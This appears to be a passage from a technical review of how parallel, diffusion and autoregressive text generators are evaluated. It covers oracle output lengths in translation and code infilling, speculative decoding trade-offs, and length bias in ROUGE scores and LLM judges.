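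Li, Zhang and colleagues studied which kinds of error cause such differences. Their strongest parallel model, DAT, produces a large set of candidate words and then links some of them into a sentence, so each word depends on the one before it. On German-to-English translation, it scored 32.3 BLEU, slightly more than the autoregressive model's 32.0, but its COMET score was 1.4 points lower, a clear deficit by Kocmi and colleagues' estimates.

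Three annotators then marked the errors in 100 translations by each model and weighted them by severity. The average total was 177 for the autoregressive model, 229 for DAT, and between 301 and 376 for three other parallel models. The sample is small, but the same two models are best under COMET.

DAT often repeats phrases. One of its translations has "by the beginning of November" at the start of the sentence and "until the beginning of November" at the end. BLEU can fail to penalize this because it mainly checks whether the output's word sequences occur in the reference. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition to weak links between words, since DAT chooses each word based only on the one before it.

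Their explanation also raises a doubt about the one-layer decoder that Kasai and colleagues proposed as a baseline. An autoregressive model with eleven encoder layers and one decoder layer repeated phrases too, though it still did better than DAT. Adding a second decoder layer reduced the repetition. Kasai and colleagues judged their one-layer decoder mostly by BLEU, so their scores may have missed some loss of quality.

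### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

More recent parallel models have higher scores, and their developers sometimes include the stronger baseline. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Iterative Refinements for Non-autoregressive Translation*, report that theirs beat the autoregressive Transformer by about one BLEU point on average. Their table also has an autoregressive model with a one-layer decoder, so readers can recompute the gain. From English to German:

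| Model | BLEU | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, standard layout | 28.41 | 1.0 |
| Autoregressive, 12 + 1 layers | 28.91 | 2.5 |
| Parallel, four rounds | 28.39 | 4.1 |
| Parallel, four rounds, with an autoregressive scorer | 29.08 | 3.1 |

Against the stronger baseline, the best four-round model gains 0.17 BLEU instead of 0.67 and is 1.2 times as fast instead of 3.1 times. The average gain over all four translation directions falls less, from 1.0 to 0.9 BLEU. However, this parallel model relies on an autoregressive model with a one-layer decoder to select which words to revise. Without the autoregressive model, it scores half a BLEU point below the stronger baseline, though it is 1.6 times as fast.

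Much of the interest in parallel text generation has moved to diffusion language models, where the same measurement problems have reappeared. In *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize evaluations that test only one input at a time or don't separate the effect of a new method from that of better engineering. In their tests, autoregressive models were the fastest in most settings. Accelerated diffusion models were sometimes faster on single inputs but fell behind as batches grew, much as Kasai and colleagues had found in translation. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, also found autoregressive models faster in batches.

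A real speed-up over another diffusion model does not show how diffusion compares with autoregressive translation. In *TRAC*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made diffusion translation between Chinese and English about twice as fast, with almost no loss in COMET score. Their baseline was Fast-dLLM, another diffusion decoder, which reserved 128 positions for every sentence and used only 12 to 22 percent of them on average. In *XLM*, Patel, Maram and colleagues (2025) report that most such models come with their own custom code, which makes systematic comparisons difficult, and they offer a shared software package as a remedy.

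Parallel models help most when one user is waiting for one translation from a graphics processor. They help much less when a service processes many requests together. Helcl and colleagues objected that translation for a single user is already fast enough, but their objection applied to small translation models. Large language models take longer, and Li, Yang and colleagues describe generating one token at a time as a major bottleneck when these models translate.

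Some tasks may also suit parallel models. When Li, Zhang and colleagues randomly replaced, deleted or reordered words in the source, two parallel models that choose each word independently lost less translation quality than the autoregressive model. The researchers suggest that an early mistake does not spread to later words in these models.

Researchers also continue to work on parallel models for speech translation and for translation into several languages at once. *Efficient One-to-Many Translation with Joint Multi-Stream Diffusion* (2026) is an example of the latter. *Transformer-Encoder Trees for Efficient Multilingual Machine Translation and Speech Translation* (2025) covers both but acknowledges that plain parallel models still trail autoregressive ones in quality.

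### When a faster model writes more

Speculative decoding speeds up an autoregressive model without replacing it. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first rejection. In the lossless version, the checking rule leaves the probability of every output unchanged. The average output length therefore stays the same, so the model finishes sooner when it accepts more tokens per check. Lossy versions accept some tokens that the lossless rule would reject, which can change the output length.

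Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested five lossy rules with twelve pairs of large and draft models on six benchmarks, 360 combinations in all. At each rule's loosest setting, the large model accepted 1.34 times as many draft tokens per check on average, but its outputs were 1.54 times as long. The number of checks determines most of the waiting time, and it follows from both figures:

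number of checks = output length / tokens per check

Suppose the lossless version generates 1,200 tokens at 3 per check, which takes 400 checks. If a lossy version generates 1.54 times as many tokens at 1.34 times as many per check, it needs 1,848 / 4.02 ≈ 460 checks. The user then waits about 15 percent longer, even though each check yields a third more tokens.

A few extreme cases raise these averages. The median output was only 8 percent longer, and the median number of checks fell by 7 percent. With one family of draft models, one rule made Llama 3.1's answers 4 to 13 times as long. In 114 of the 360 combinations, the lossy version needed more checks than the lossless one.

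Accuracy also fell by at least two percentage points in 198 of the 300 combinations with gradable answers. In one programming test, a rule cut the number of checks by more than half, but accuracy dropped from 58 to 2 percent. The most cautious rule reduced checks by 14 percent on average and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

The extra text was mostly wasted. Wang, Xu and colleagues took 1,132 runs in which the model was still reasoning close to its token limit and forced it to stop and answer. The number of correct answers rose from 126 to 439.

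## Giving the decoder the length of the reference answer

A fixed-length decoder needs the number of output positions before it starts, and in a test a researcher can get this number by counting the tokens in the reference answer. In two recent experiments, using this count, called the oracle length, raised a translation model's score by about 4 BLEU and a programming model's by nearly 38 percentage points, even though the count contains none of the answer's words.

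### What the length gives away

For an input x and an answer y with L tokens,

log p(y | x) = log p(L | x) + log p(y | L, x)

The equation holds for any text generator, because each answer has exactly one length. The length term, log p(L | x), is the log-probability the model assigns to the right length. The wording term, log p(y | L, x), is the log-probability it assigns to the right words given that length. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so both terms can only lower the total. Supplying the oracle length sets the length term to zero.

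Suppose a model translating "Thank you." gives a probability of 0.3 to each of "Danke.", "Danke schön." and "Vielen Dank.", and a total of 0.1 to longer translations. If the reference is "Danke schön.", its probability of 0.3 is the probability of a three-token translation, 0.6, times the probability of that wording given the length, 0.5. Giving the decoder the reference length removes the first factor, so the probability rises to 0.5. If the reference is "Danke.", giving the decoder its length raises its probability from 0.3 to 1, because the model has no other two-token translation.

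An autoregressive model also has to get the length right, since it can produce its end-of-sequence token too early or too late. If a researcher gives the reference length to a fixed-length model but not to its autoregressive baseline, the baseline's score depends on both length and wording, while the fixed-length model's score depends only on wording.

*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) measured how much accuracy a network can lose by having to decide when to stop. The researchers trained networks on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. In one task, which turns commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions, an ordinary network trained on lists of up to 33 actions got 45 percent of the longer lists exactly right. When the researchers blocked its end-of-sequence token and cut its output at the correct length, the same network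 got 74 percent. Another network, trained without any end-of-sequence token and also cut at the correct length, got 99 percent. The paper compares the 99 percent only with the 74 percent, and its table describes the ordinary scores as "not comparable to the other rows".

An autoregressive translation model can also benefit from information about the reference length. Newman and colleagues trained a Transformer on German sentences with English translations of up to 25 tokens. They let it generate past the end of each translation, then cut the output wherever BLEU was highest within seven tokens of the reference length. BLEU rose from 28.75 to 29.29 on sentences of lengths seen in training, and from 13.32 to 17.14 on longer ones.

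### Lengths that a real system could use

The simplest way to estimate an output length is to multiply the input length by a ratio from the training data. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *How does Length Prediction Influence the Performance of Non-Autoregressive Translation?*, counted 1.098 German tokens per English token in their training text but 1.040 in the test set. For an English sentence of 25 tokens, those ratios give about 27 and 26 German tokens. The ratio also tends to fall as sentences get longer, and an estimate from a single ratio depends only on the length of the input sentence.

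A trained predictor can estimate the length from the encoder's representation of the whole sentence. It may predict the length directly, the difference from the source length, or a count for each source token, as Gu and colleagues' model did. From English to German, the predictor that Wang, Guo and colleagues tested was off from the reference length by 2.6 tokens on average. The autoregressive teacher's translations differed from it by 2.9 tokens, yet the teacher scored 28.0 BLEU and the parallel model 25.3. Good translations often differ in length from the reference, so a predictor's error doesn't reliably indicate translation quality.

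A system can also try several lengths and keep the output it scores as most probable, or use an autoregressive model to choose among the outputs. This needs no information from the reference, but the extra attempts count towards the inference budget. Other systems change the length during decoding. The Levenshtein Transformer, for example, inserts empty positions into an unfinished sentence, fills them, and deletes tokens it predicts should be removed.

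All of these methods use only the input and the training data, so a score from any of them can support a claim about the system's performance.

### Filling a gap in a program

Code infilling is the task of writing the missing part of a program from the code before and after it. Autoregressive models usually read the code on both sides of the gap, then write the missing part and stop. A diffusion model fills a row of masked positions between the two sides, and somebody has to choose how many. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (Liu, Yang and Su, 2026) gives an example where the correct answer has ten tokens. With four positions, the model's code broke off too early, and with 16, the model added code that could divide by zero.

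Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DreamOn*, present a method that lets a diffusion model change the number of positions as it works. They tested it on HumanEval-Infilling, which removes one or more lines from working Python programs and runs the completed programs. The table gives pass@1 scores:

| Model | Positions in the gap | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, autoregressive | Stops by itself | 92.6 | 58.7 |
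| Dream-Coder-7B, diffusion | 64 | 55.5 | 43.2 |
| Dream-Coder-7B, diffusion | Reference length | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Dream-Coder-7B with DreamOn | Starts at 64 and adjusts | 92.1 | 63.8 |

The oracle length reverses the ranking of the first two models. On single-line gaps, Dream-Coder trails by 37.1 points without it and leads by 0.7 points with it. On multi-line gaps, a deficit of 15.5 points becomes a lead of 10.3. A programmer could not get these results, because the number of tokens in the missing code is unknown until the code is written.

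The single-line lead is also fragile. Liu, Yang and Su tested a base version of Dream-Coder with the oracle length, and it scored 88.1, below Qwen. The multi-line lead is larger, and about half of it remains when DreamOn replaces the oracle. The score is then 63.8, which is 5.1 points above Qwen. A paper could use that comparison to support a system claim.

Plain Dream-Coder with 64 positions, as in the table, is a weak baseline for single-line gaps, which average fewer than nine tokens. It scores 72.6 with 16 positions, the best of the five fixed lengths that Wu and colleagues tried, which reduces DreamOn's gain from 36.6 points to 19.5. On multi-line gaps, 64 was the best fixed length.

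### Separating length control from extra training

DreamOn adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary. When the model writes the expand token, the program replaces it with two masked positions. When the model writes the delete token, the program removes that position. If all the positions to its right in the gap are still masked, the program removes those too. To teach the model these tokens, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 110,000 Python exercises with solutions. In some, they merged neighbouring tokens of the solution into an expand token. They also put up to 64 delete tokens at the end of the missing part.

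Plain Dream-Coder did not have this extra training, so DreamOn's gain could come from the exercises instead of from the control of length. The researchers also tested versions of DreamOn that could not add positions or could not delete them. These had the same extra training. Single-line scores:

| Version | 4 positions | 64 positions | Reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Dream-Coder, no extra training | 24.9 | 55.5 | 93.3 |
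| DreamOn without adding | 25.1 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| DreamOn without deleting | 87.8 | 37.8 | 93.3 |
| DreamOn | 88.7 | 92.1 | 91.6 |

With only four positions, a version that cannot add more does no better than the plain model, despite its 110,000 extra examples. With 64 positions, a version that cannot delete does much worse than the plain model. None of the fine-tuned versions beats the plain model when every version is given the reference length. The exercises therefore did little or nothing to improve the code itself, and nearly all of the gain came from controlling its length.

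The most direct control would be Dream-Coder fine-tuned on the same exercises without either special token. Wu and colleagues ran that control on another task, using Dream-7B, a more general diffusion model, to write a missing sentence in a short story. They trained the fixed-length version and DreamOn on the same stories. The fixed-length version had ROUGE-L scores between 18.9 and 29.8, depending on the number of positions, while DreamOn stayed between 30.6 and 31.6. When the missing sentence was the last one, the fixed-length version with eight positions scored 25.1, and DreamOn's best score was 24.6. DreamOn thus adds little or nothing if a suitable length is already known. Its advantage is that users don't have to find one, which they would have no easy way to do without reference answers.

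Liu, Yang and Su choose the gap's length without extra training. Their program masks the whole gap, runs the model once, and averages the probabilities of the model's top choices across the masked positions. It repeats this for nearby lengths and moves towards the one with the highest average. Short gaps get high averages whatever the correct length is, so the program divides each average by a typical value for that length before comparing them.

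This search raised the score of the base version of Dream-Coder from 55.4 to 76.2 when it started from eight positions, close to the average length of the missing lines. When it started from 32 positions, the score rose only from 53.9 to 59.0. The oracle score of 88.1 is well above both final scores, so it would overstate what users of this method would get.

### Choosing a length for each sentence

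Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation*, apply a similar idea to translation. They write that diffusion translation models often get their output length from the reference during evaluation, or else from one ratio for the whole corpus. Their own method, Entropy-Valley, chooses among several lengths for each sentence:

1. Count the tokens in the source sentence.
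2. Multiply the count by five ratios, round down, and add one position for the end-of-sequence token. For English to Chinese the ratios run from 0.70 to 0.90, so a source of 20 tokens gives candidate lengths from 15 to 19.
3. For each candidate, mask every position and run the model once. The model returns a probability for every possible token at every position.
4. Calculate the entropy at each position, −Σ p log p. It is zero if the model is certain of one token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.
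5. Average the entropy over all positions except the last, and choose the candidate with the lowest average.
6. Translate with that length in 32 rounds, filling the positions with the lowest entropy first.

Entropy-Valley is based on the idea that a model will be unsure what to write if it has too few or too many positions for a sentence. For "Tap Reset Now.", the corpus ratio gives five positions, and the Chinese translation loses its verb. Entropy-Valley chooses six, and the translation keeps the verb. The method can also choose badly. For "Please give me a moment.", the corpus ratio gives six positions, the same as the reference, but Entropy-Valley chooses seven, and the COMET score falls from 93 to 77.

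The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 200,000 sentence pairs for each direction. They also fine-tuned an autoregressive model of the same size, LLaMA-3, on the same pairs. The scores are averages of three training runs:

| Source of the length | English to Chinese, BLEU | English to Chinese, COMET | Chinese to English, COMET | English to German, COMET |
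|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus ratio | 36.72 | 83.45 | 82.66 | 71.70 |
| Entropy-Valley | 38.57 | 85.17 | 84.31 | 72.40 |
| Reference | 40.81 | 86.10 | 85.19 | 73.82 |
| Autoregressive model | – | 85.07 | 83.68 | 81.19 |

From English to Chinese, the diffusion model leads the autoregressive model by 1.0 COMET when it is given the reference length. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that human judges would usually agree with a lead of that size. With Entropy-Valley, the lead is only 0.1, and with the corpus ratio, the diffusion model trails by 1.6. Most of the lead therefore disappears when neither system is given the reference length.

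Human evaluation also showed some of Entropy-Valley's improvement over the corpus ratio. Three professional translators compared the two methods' outputs for 100 sentences in each direction between English and Chinese. From Chinese to English, a majority of the translators preferred Entropy-Valley's output for 45 sentences and the corpus ratio's for 25. From English to Chinese, the counts were 28 and 19, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

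### The share of the gap that a method closes

Zhan and colleagues summarize their results with a measure called gap closure:

gap closure = (selector − ratio) / (reference length − ratio)

Each term in the gap closure formula is the score obtained with the corresponding source of length. For English to Chinese, gap closure in BLEU is (38.57 − 36.72) / (40.81 − 36.72), or 45 percent. In COMET it is 65 percent for the same translations, so a gap closure figure is hard to interpret without knowing the metric.

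The measure becomes unstable when the reference length is hardly better than the ratio. If the gap is 2.65 COMET points, as it is from English to Chinese, an error of 0.1 points in the selector's score changes gap closure by about 4 percentage points. If the gap is 0.27 points, the same error changes it by 37. Zhan and colleagues report such a case from English to German, where they translated in only two rounds:

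| Rounds | Corpus ratio | Entropy-Valley | Reference length | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.15 | 40.30 | 39.42 | 426% |
| 32 | 72.09 | 72.43 | 74.17 | 16% |
| 128 | 75.45 | 75.16 | 77.58 | −14% |

The 426 percent is so high because the formula divides Entropy-Valley's 1.15-point gain over the corpus ratio by a gap of only 0.27, not because the selector is remarkable. All three translations are very poor by COMET's standards. At 128 rounds, the gap is large enough to give a stable percentage, which is negative because Entropy-Valley scores slightly below the corpus ratio. These scores come from one training run. Over three runs at 32 rounds, the average closure was 33 percent, twice the figure in the table. Readers need the three scores as well as the percentage.

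How much of the gap Entropy-Valley closes also depends on how well the researchers chose the baseline's ratio. On a sample of 500 Chinese-to-English sentences, the usual ratio of 1.2 scores 82.98 COMET and Entropy-Valley scores 84.53, which closes 57 percent of the gap. A ratio of 1.4 scores 83.90, and Entropy-Valley closes 35 percent of the gap from this stronger baseline. In BLEU, a ratio of 1.3 does slightly better than Entropy-Valley, with 25.57 against 25.45. The better ratios have an unfair advantage, since the researchers found them using scores on the same test sentences.

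Entropy-Valley also had some of that advantage. Zhan and colleagues say they chose its candidate ratios partly from comparisons on subsets of the test data. This choice affected the results on 200 English-to-German sentences, where the published candidates closed 56 percent of the gap and a wider set closed 36 percent. The method never uses the reference length of the sentence it is translating, but the references influenced which lengths it could consider, so its scores are probably a little too high.

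A further test suggests that the gain does not come only from that choice. For German to French, the researchers used one set of candidates on held-out news sentences, then reused it unchanged on a separate test set, FLORES. Entropy-Valley beat the fixed ratio on FLORES by 0.8 to 0.9 COMET points.

### The reference length is not an upper bound

Wu and colleagues describe the score with the reference length as an approximate upper bound, and Zhan and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. But a model could score higher with a different length, because the reference is only one of many correct answers and its length isn't always the best one for the model. For example, a model that would translate a sentence well in eight tokens may do worse if it has to use the reference's ten.

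Wang, Guo and colleagues tested this with CMLM, the parallel model that works in rounds. Using the reference length instead of one from an ordinary length predictor, which any user could run, raised its BLEU score by 0.5 to 0.9 points in three translation directions. From Romanian to English, it lowered the score from 32.41 to 31.99.

For English to German, they also translated each sentence at every length between the predicted length and the reference length, and kept the candidate that needed the fewest edits to match the reference. BLEU reached 28.69, compared with 25.84 for the reference length alone and 25.32 for the predicted length. No user could get the 28.69, because choosing the candidates required the full text of the references. But the experiment shows that a model often does best at a length other than the reference length, even when the score measures similarity to the reference.

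The oracle length helps more when the reference resembles what the model would produce. CMLM was trained on a teacher model's translations. When Wang, Guo and colleagues used the teacher's translations of the test sentences as references, the oracle length raised English-to-German BLEU by 3.3, compared with 0.5 for human references.

Giving the decoder the reference length helps less when the model has few rounds to correct itself. After one round, 15.4 percent of CMLM's tokens were repetitions with the reference length, compared with 12.8 percent with the predicted length. Later rounds removed this disadvantage. Entropy-Valley's 426 percent also came from a test with very few rounds, in which the reference length was not the best choice.

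### Forcing the length on an autoregressive model

If the oracle length gives a fixed-length model an unfair advantage, an obvious remedy is to give it to the autoregressive baseline as well. Niehues (2020), in *Machine Translation with Unsupervised Length-Constraints*, tried this with a system that translates talks from German to English. Each method in the table forces the translation to have exactly as many tokens as the reference:

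| How the system gets the length | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 30.80 |
| The program blocks the end-of-sequence token until the right position, then forces it | 28.32 |
| An extra token before the source sentence states the length | 28.56 |
| The decoder receives the number of remaining tokens at each step | 27.88 |
| The decoder counts positions from the end instead of the start | 28.80 |

All four methods lowered BLEU, by 2.0 to 2.9 points. Scores on a second metric, which compares meaning instead of exact words, also got worse. When the program only blocks the end-of-sequence token, the model cannot plan for the required length, which may explain some of the loss. The other three models had the length from the start and did no better overall. Niehues suggests that the system rarely produces a translation with exactly the reference length, so the requirement makes its task harder. The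 teacher's translations in the CMLM experiment also differed from the reference length by almost three tokens on average.

These results seem to conflict with the gains that Newman and colleagues found, but Niehues imposed one length on each translation, while Newman and colleagues tried many stopping points and kept the one with the highest BLEU. That selection cannot lower BLEU if the ordinary stopping point is among those tried.

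Forcing both systems to use the reference length can unfairly favor the fixed-length model, because it may raise that model's score and lower the autoregressive model's. When the claim is about a method, it is safer to let each system determine its own length from the input. If researchers also want to compare the systems with the reference length provided, they should let the autoregressive model ignore it when that gives a better result on the development set.

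### When the input determines the length

In some tasks, the correct output length follows from the input. A part-of-speech tagger, for example, has to produce one tag for each word. Niehues and Cho, whose network learned to translate and tag at the same time, found that it usually, but not always, produced the right number of tags. They then made the decoder produce exactly one tag per word. This required no information from the reference answer, since the words can be counted in the input sentence.

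The count must be in words, but their network read smaller units. Its software might split "Geburtsfehler" (birth defect) into two or three tokens, but the word needs only one tag, so the program must count the words before it splits them.

In languages written without spaces, such as Chinese and Japanese, it is harder to judge whether a tagger can fairly be given the number of words. The number is ordinary input if a program divides the text into words, but if human annotators divided it, the tagger has information that users would lack. The systems being compared should at least use the same division into words, and claims about how well a system would work for users should be based on text that a program divided.

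A length limit can also be part of the task. Niehues wanted translations short enough for captions and set the limits at 80 and 50 percent of the source length, expressly to avoid using the reference. Summarization systems often have a word limit too, which is fair if every system has the same one.

### When a table may include the oracle length

A table can include a score obtained with the reference length if it labels the source of that length and also reports the same system's score with a length that users could obtain. Readers can then see how much the system's choice of length lowers its score. The paper should base its claims about rival systems on the second score.

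In Zhan and colleagues' English-to-German results, for example, LLaDA scores 7.4 COMET points below the autoregressive model even when given the reference length. A better length selector would therefore probably not close most of the gap, and researchers who want to improve German translation should look for another cause of it.

Researchers can also use an oracle length to hold one part of a system constant while they vary another. Zhan and colleagues gave every version of their English-to-Chinese system the reference length and changed the order in which it filled the positions. Six orders that used the source sentence or the model's confidence differed by at most 0.8 COMET, while the gap between using the corpus ratio and using the reference length was 2.65. The comparison between the six orders is fair because all of them had the same oracle information, although the best order might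 be different with estimated lengths.

The oracle score is not proper evidence that a fixed-length model outperforms an autoregressive one that had to decide when to stop. Dream-Coder, a diffusion model, leads by 10.3 points on multi-line gaps when it is given the oracle length, but the plain model with 64 positions trails by 15.5 points. Labelling the oracle score an "upper bound" does not correct the problem if the paper's abstract or conclusion relies on the comparison.

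Researchers can check whether a system uses oracle information by deleting the reference answers and running it again. If it cannot run, or its outputs change, it was using them. The check does not detect whether the references influenced the settings earlier, as they did with Entropy-Valley's candidate ratios. To avoid this, Liu, Yang and Su used 100 benchmark problems to estimate how confidence changes with length, and left those problems out of the test.

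## Output length as a shared limit in summarization

A summary has no single correct length, so one program may reasonably condense a news article into 45 words and another into 85. Even if neither program had any information about the reference summary, their scores may not be comparable, because length affects the usual scores regardless of how well a program picks out the important points.

### Why F1 does not remove the effect

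Researchers turn ROUGE-1's count of shared words into a percentage in three ways:

recall = shared words / words in the reference

precision = shared words / words in the summary

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Adding words to a summary cannot lower its recall, so longer summaries tend to score higher on recall. Shorter summaries tend to score higher on precision, because every added word that does not match the reference lowers it. F1 combines precision and recall.

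Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, give an example with a 26-word news sentence. It begins "a german registered container ship ran aground at the entrance to the french port", and its reference headline is "container ship runs aground in french port". A program that just copies the start of the sentence would get these scores:

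| Words copied | Shared words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 43% | 38% | 40% |
| 14 | 5 | 71% | 36% | 48% |
| 26 | 5 | 71% | 19% | 30% |

The 14-word copy has the highest F1 although it is twice as long as the reference. Adding words raises F1 whenever the share of them that match is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 40 percent, more than one in five added words must match, and two of the next six do. None of the last twelve match, so F1 falls. The lower a system's F1, the fewer matches it needs to gain from extra words.

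Summarization researchers used to avoid the problem by fixing the length of summaries. The 2004 DUC contest, for example, cut every summary at 75 characters and measured recall. From 2015 on, researchers working on neural systems abandoned fixed lengths and switched to F1 because it can penalize long summaries. As the example shows, F1 may penalize a summary only when it is much longer than the reference.

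### Comparing systems within a length bracket

Schumann and colleagues measured how output length affects ROUGE scores on 1,951 news sentences whose headlines served as references. The headlines average eight words, so the usual baseline copies the first eight words of the sentence. When they varied that number, ROUGE-1 F1 peaked at about 18 words, 4.2 points above the usual baseline.

They propose reporting every system's average output length and comparing only systems in the same length bracket. This changes the verdict on two earlier systems, one by Fevry and Phang and one by Baziotis and colleagues, which shorten sentences by about half:

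| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first 8 words | 7.9 | 21.39 |
| Copy the first half of the sentence | 14.6 | 24.97 |
| Fevry and Phang | 14.8 | 23.16 |
| Baziotis and colleagues | 15.1 | 24.70 |
| Schumann and colleagues, set to half length | 14.9 | 25.58 |

The two earlier systems score 1.8 and 3.3 points above the eight-word baseline, but 1.8 and 0.3 points below a baseline of their own length. Schumann and colleagues' system scores 4.2 points above the eight-word baseline and 0.6 points above a baseline of its own length.

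Grouping systems into length brackets makes their output lengths only roughly equal. In the ten-word bracket, another version of their system scores 27.52 with an average of 9.8 words, and a competing system by Wang and Lee scores 27.29 with 10.8. Copying ten words instead of eight raises the simple baseline's score by 1.6 points, so one extra word may raise a score by more than the 0.2 points separating the two systems. The extra word probably helped Wang and Lee's system, which makes the other system's narrow lead more credible.

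### Dividing by the score of random sentences

Length brackets are of little use when every system writes summaries of a different length. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) proposes a correction for that case. The paper tested 16 systems, whose summaries averaged 43 to 85 words, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In that range, F1 generally rises with length, and it starts to decline only at around 100 words. Even a program that picks sentences at random gains about five F1 points between 43 and 85 words.

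Their correction divides a system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences with the same average length. A result of 1.35 means 35 percent better than random. Some of the systems, with ratios calculated from unrounded scores:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first three sentences | 85 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 1.35 |
| Neural sentence selection | 82 | 40.9 | 29.6 | 1.38 |
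| The same, with sentences shortened | 43 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 1.47 |
| Bottom-up, which writes its own sentences | 55 | 41.2 | 27.2 | 1.52 |
| TextRank, limit of 50 words | 50 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.33 |
| TextRank, limit of 70 words | 71 | 36.3 | 28.8 | 1.26 |

Shortening the selected sentences lowers plain F1 by 4.7 points but moves the system up to third of 16 after the length correction. Bottom-up has the highest plain F1 and ranks second after the correction, just behind its Transformer version (1.54), so its lead over the other systems does not depend on length.

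The correction may favour short summaries. TextRank, which ranks sentences by how central they are to the article, gets a better ratio when the length limit is lower. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be because its top-ranked sentences are its best, but they also note that short summaries can more easily improve on random ones by a large percentage. They decided against penalizing summaries that differ in length from the reference, since that would treat the reference's length as ideal.

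Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, found that most of 14 automatic metrics give higher scores to longer summaries. To separate length from quality, they shuffled the summaries and scored each against the wrong article's reference. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, moving a summary up ten percentiles in length raised ROUGE-1 by an estimated 0.72 points with the right references and 0.46 with the wrong ones. Most of the gain from length therefore did not depend on whether the summary matched the article.

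Guo and Vosoughi also checked whether corrections bring the metrics' rankings of systems closer to human ratings of coherence. Sun and colleagues' correction reduced agreement for 5 of the 14 metrics. Guo and Vosoughi's correction, which estimates the score a summary would get at the reference's length, reduced it for only one. They chose the strength of their correction using the same human ratings, which biases that result in its favor, but at every strength they tried, it improved agreement more on average than Sun and colleagues' correction did.

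Human raters can also favor longer summaries. When Sun and colleagues showed people the opening sentences of articles, raising the limit from 50 to 110 words raised the average informativeness rating from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked raters to judge how well each summary used its length, as if a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens. With that instruction, length had no significant effect.

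### One word limit for every system

If all the programs accept a word limit, an experimenter can set the same one for each. Bhattacharya, Poddar and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Extractive Summarization of Legal Case Documents*, compared their program, DELSumm, with eleven others on 50 judgments of India's Supreme Court. Two senior law students had summarized each judgment by selecting about a third of its text. For each judgment, the limit was the average word count of the students' summaries.

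No program was allowed a longer summary than the others, so the ranking is fair with respect to length. DELSumm's ROUGE-2 F1 is 42.2 and the runner-up's is 41.5, a difference that is not statistically significant. DELSumm used human-made labels for the role of each sentence, such as "facts" or "final judgment", but the researchers report a negligible drop when a program supplied the labels.

The absolute scores still use oracle information. A lawyer with a new judgment has no expert summaries to take a word count from, so 42.2 is not quite the score DELSumm would get in practice. The difference may be small here, because a limit of one third of each judgment would often be close to the students' average. Running all twelve programs with the one-third limit would measure the difference and keep the comparison equal.

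Systems compared across papers may not share the same output-length limit. *Summarization with Precise Length Control* (2023) reports that earlier length-control methods all used the reference length for their ROUGE scores, while its own system can predict a length.

### When a language model is the judge

Many comparisons now use a language model to choose the better of two answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four such judges compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74 percent of the decided pairs, although winners and losers differed by only 13 to 14 words on average.

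The longer summaries may also have been better. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from quality by expanding answers to about 2.8 times their length in a way that should not have changed the verdict. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on another benchmark, but warned against generalizing from that test. The size of the bias thus depends on both the judge and the test.

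AlpacaEval is a benchmark with 805 instructions of the kind people give to chatbots. A GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4, and the model's score is its win rate. The baseline scores 50 percent against itself by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that its win rate rose to 64.3 percent when they asked it for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9 percent when they asked it to be concise.

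They correct for this with a regression that estimates the win rate at equal length:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

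φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add to −0.4 and the length term is 0.6. The predicted probability that the judge chooses the model is then logistic(0.2), or 55 percent. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent.

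With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 across the three prompts. The range narrowed less for some other models. An older GPT-4's win rate, for example, ranged from 9.4 to 23.2 before the correction and from 21.6 to 33.8 after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

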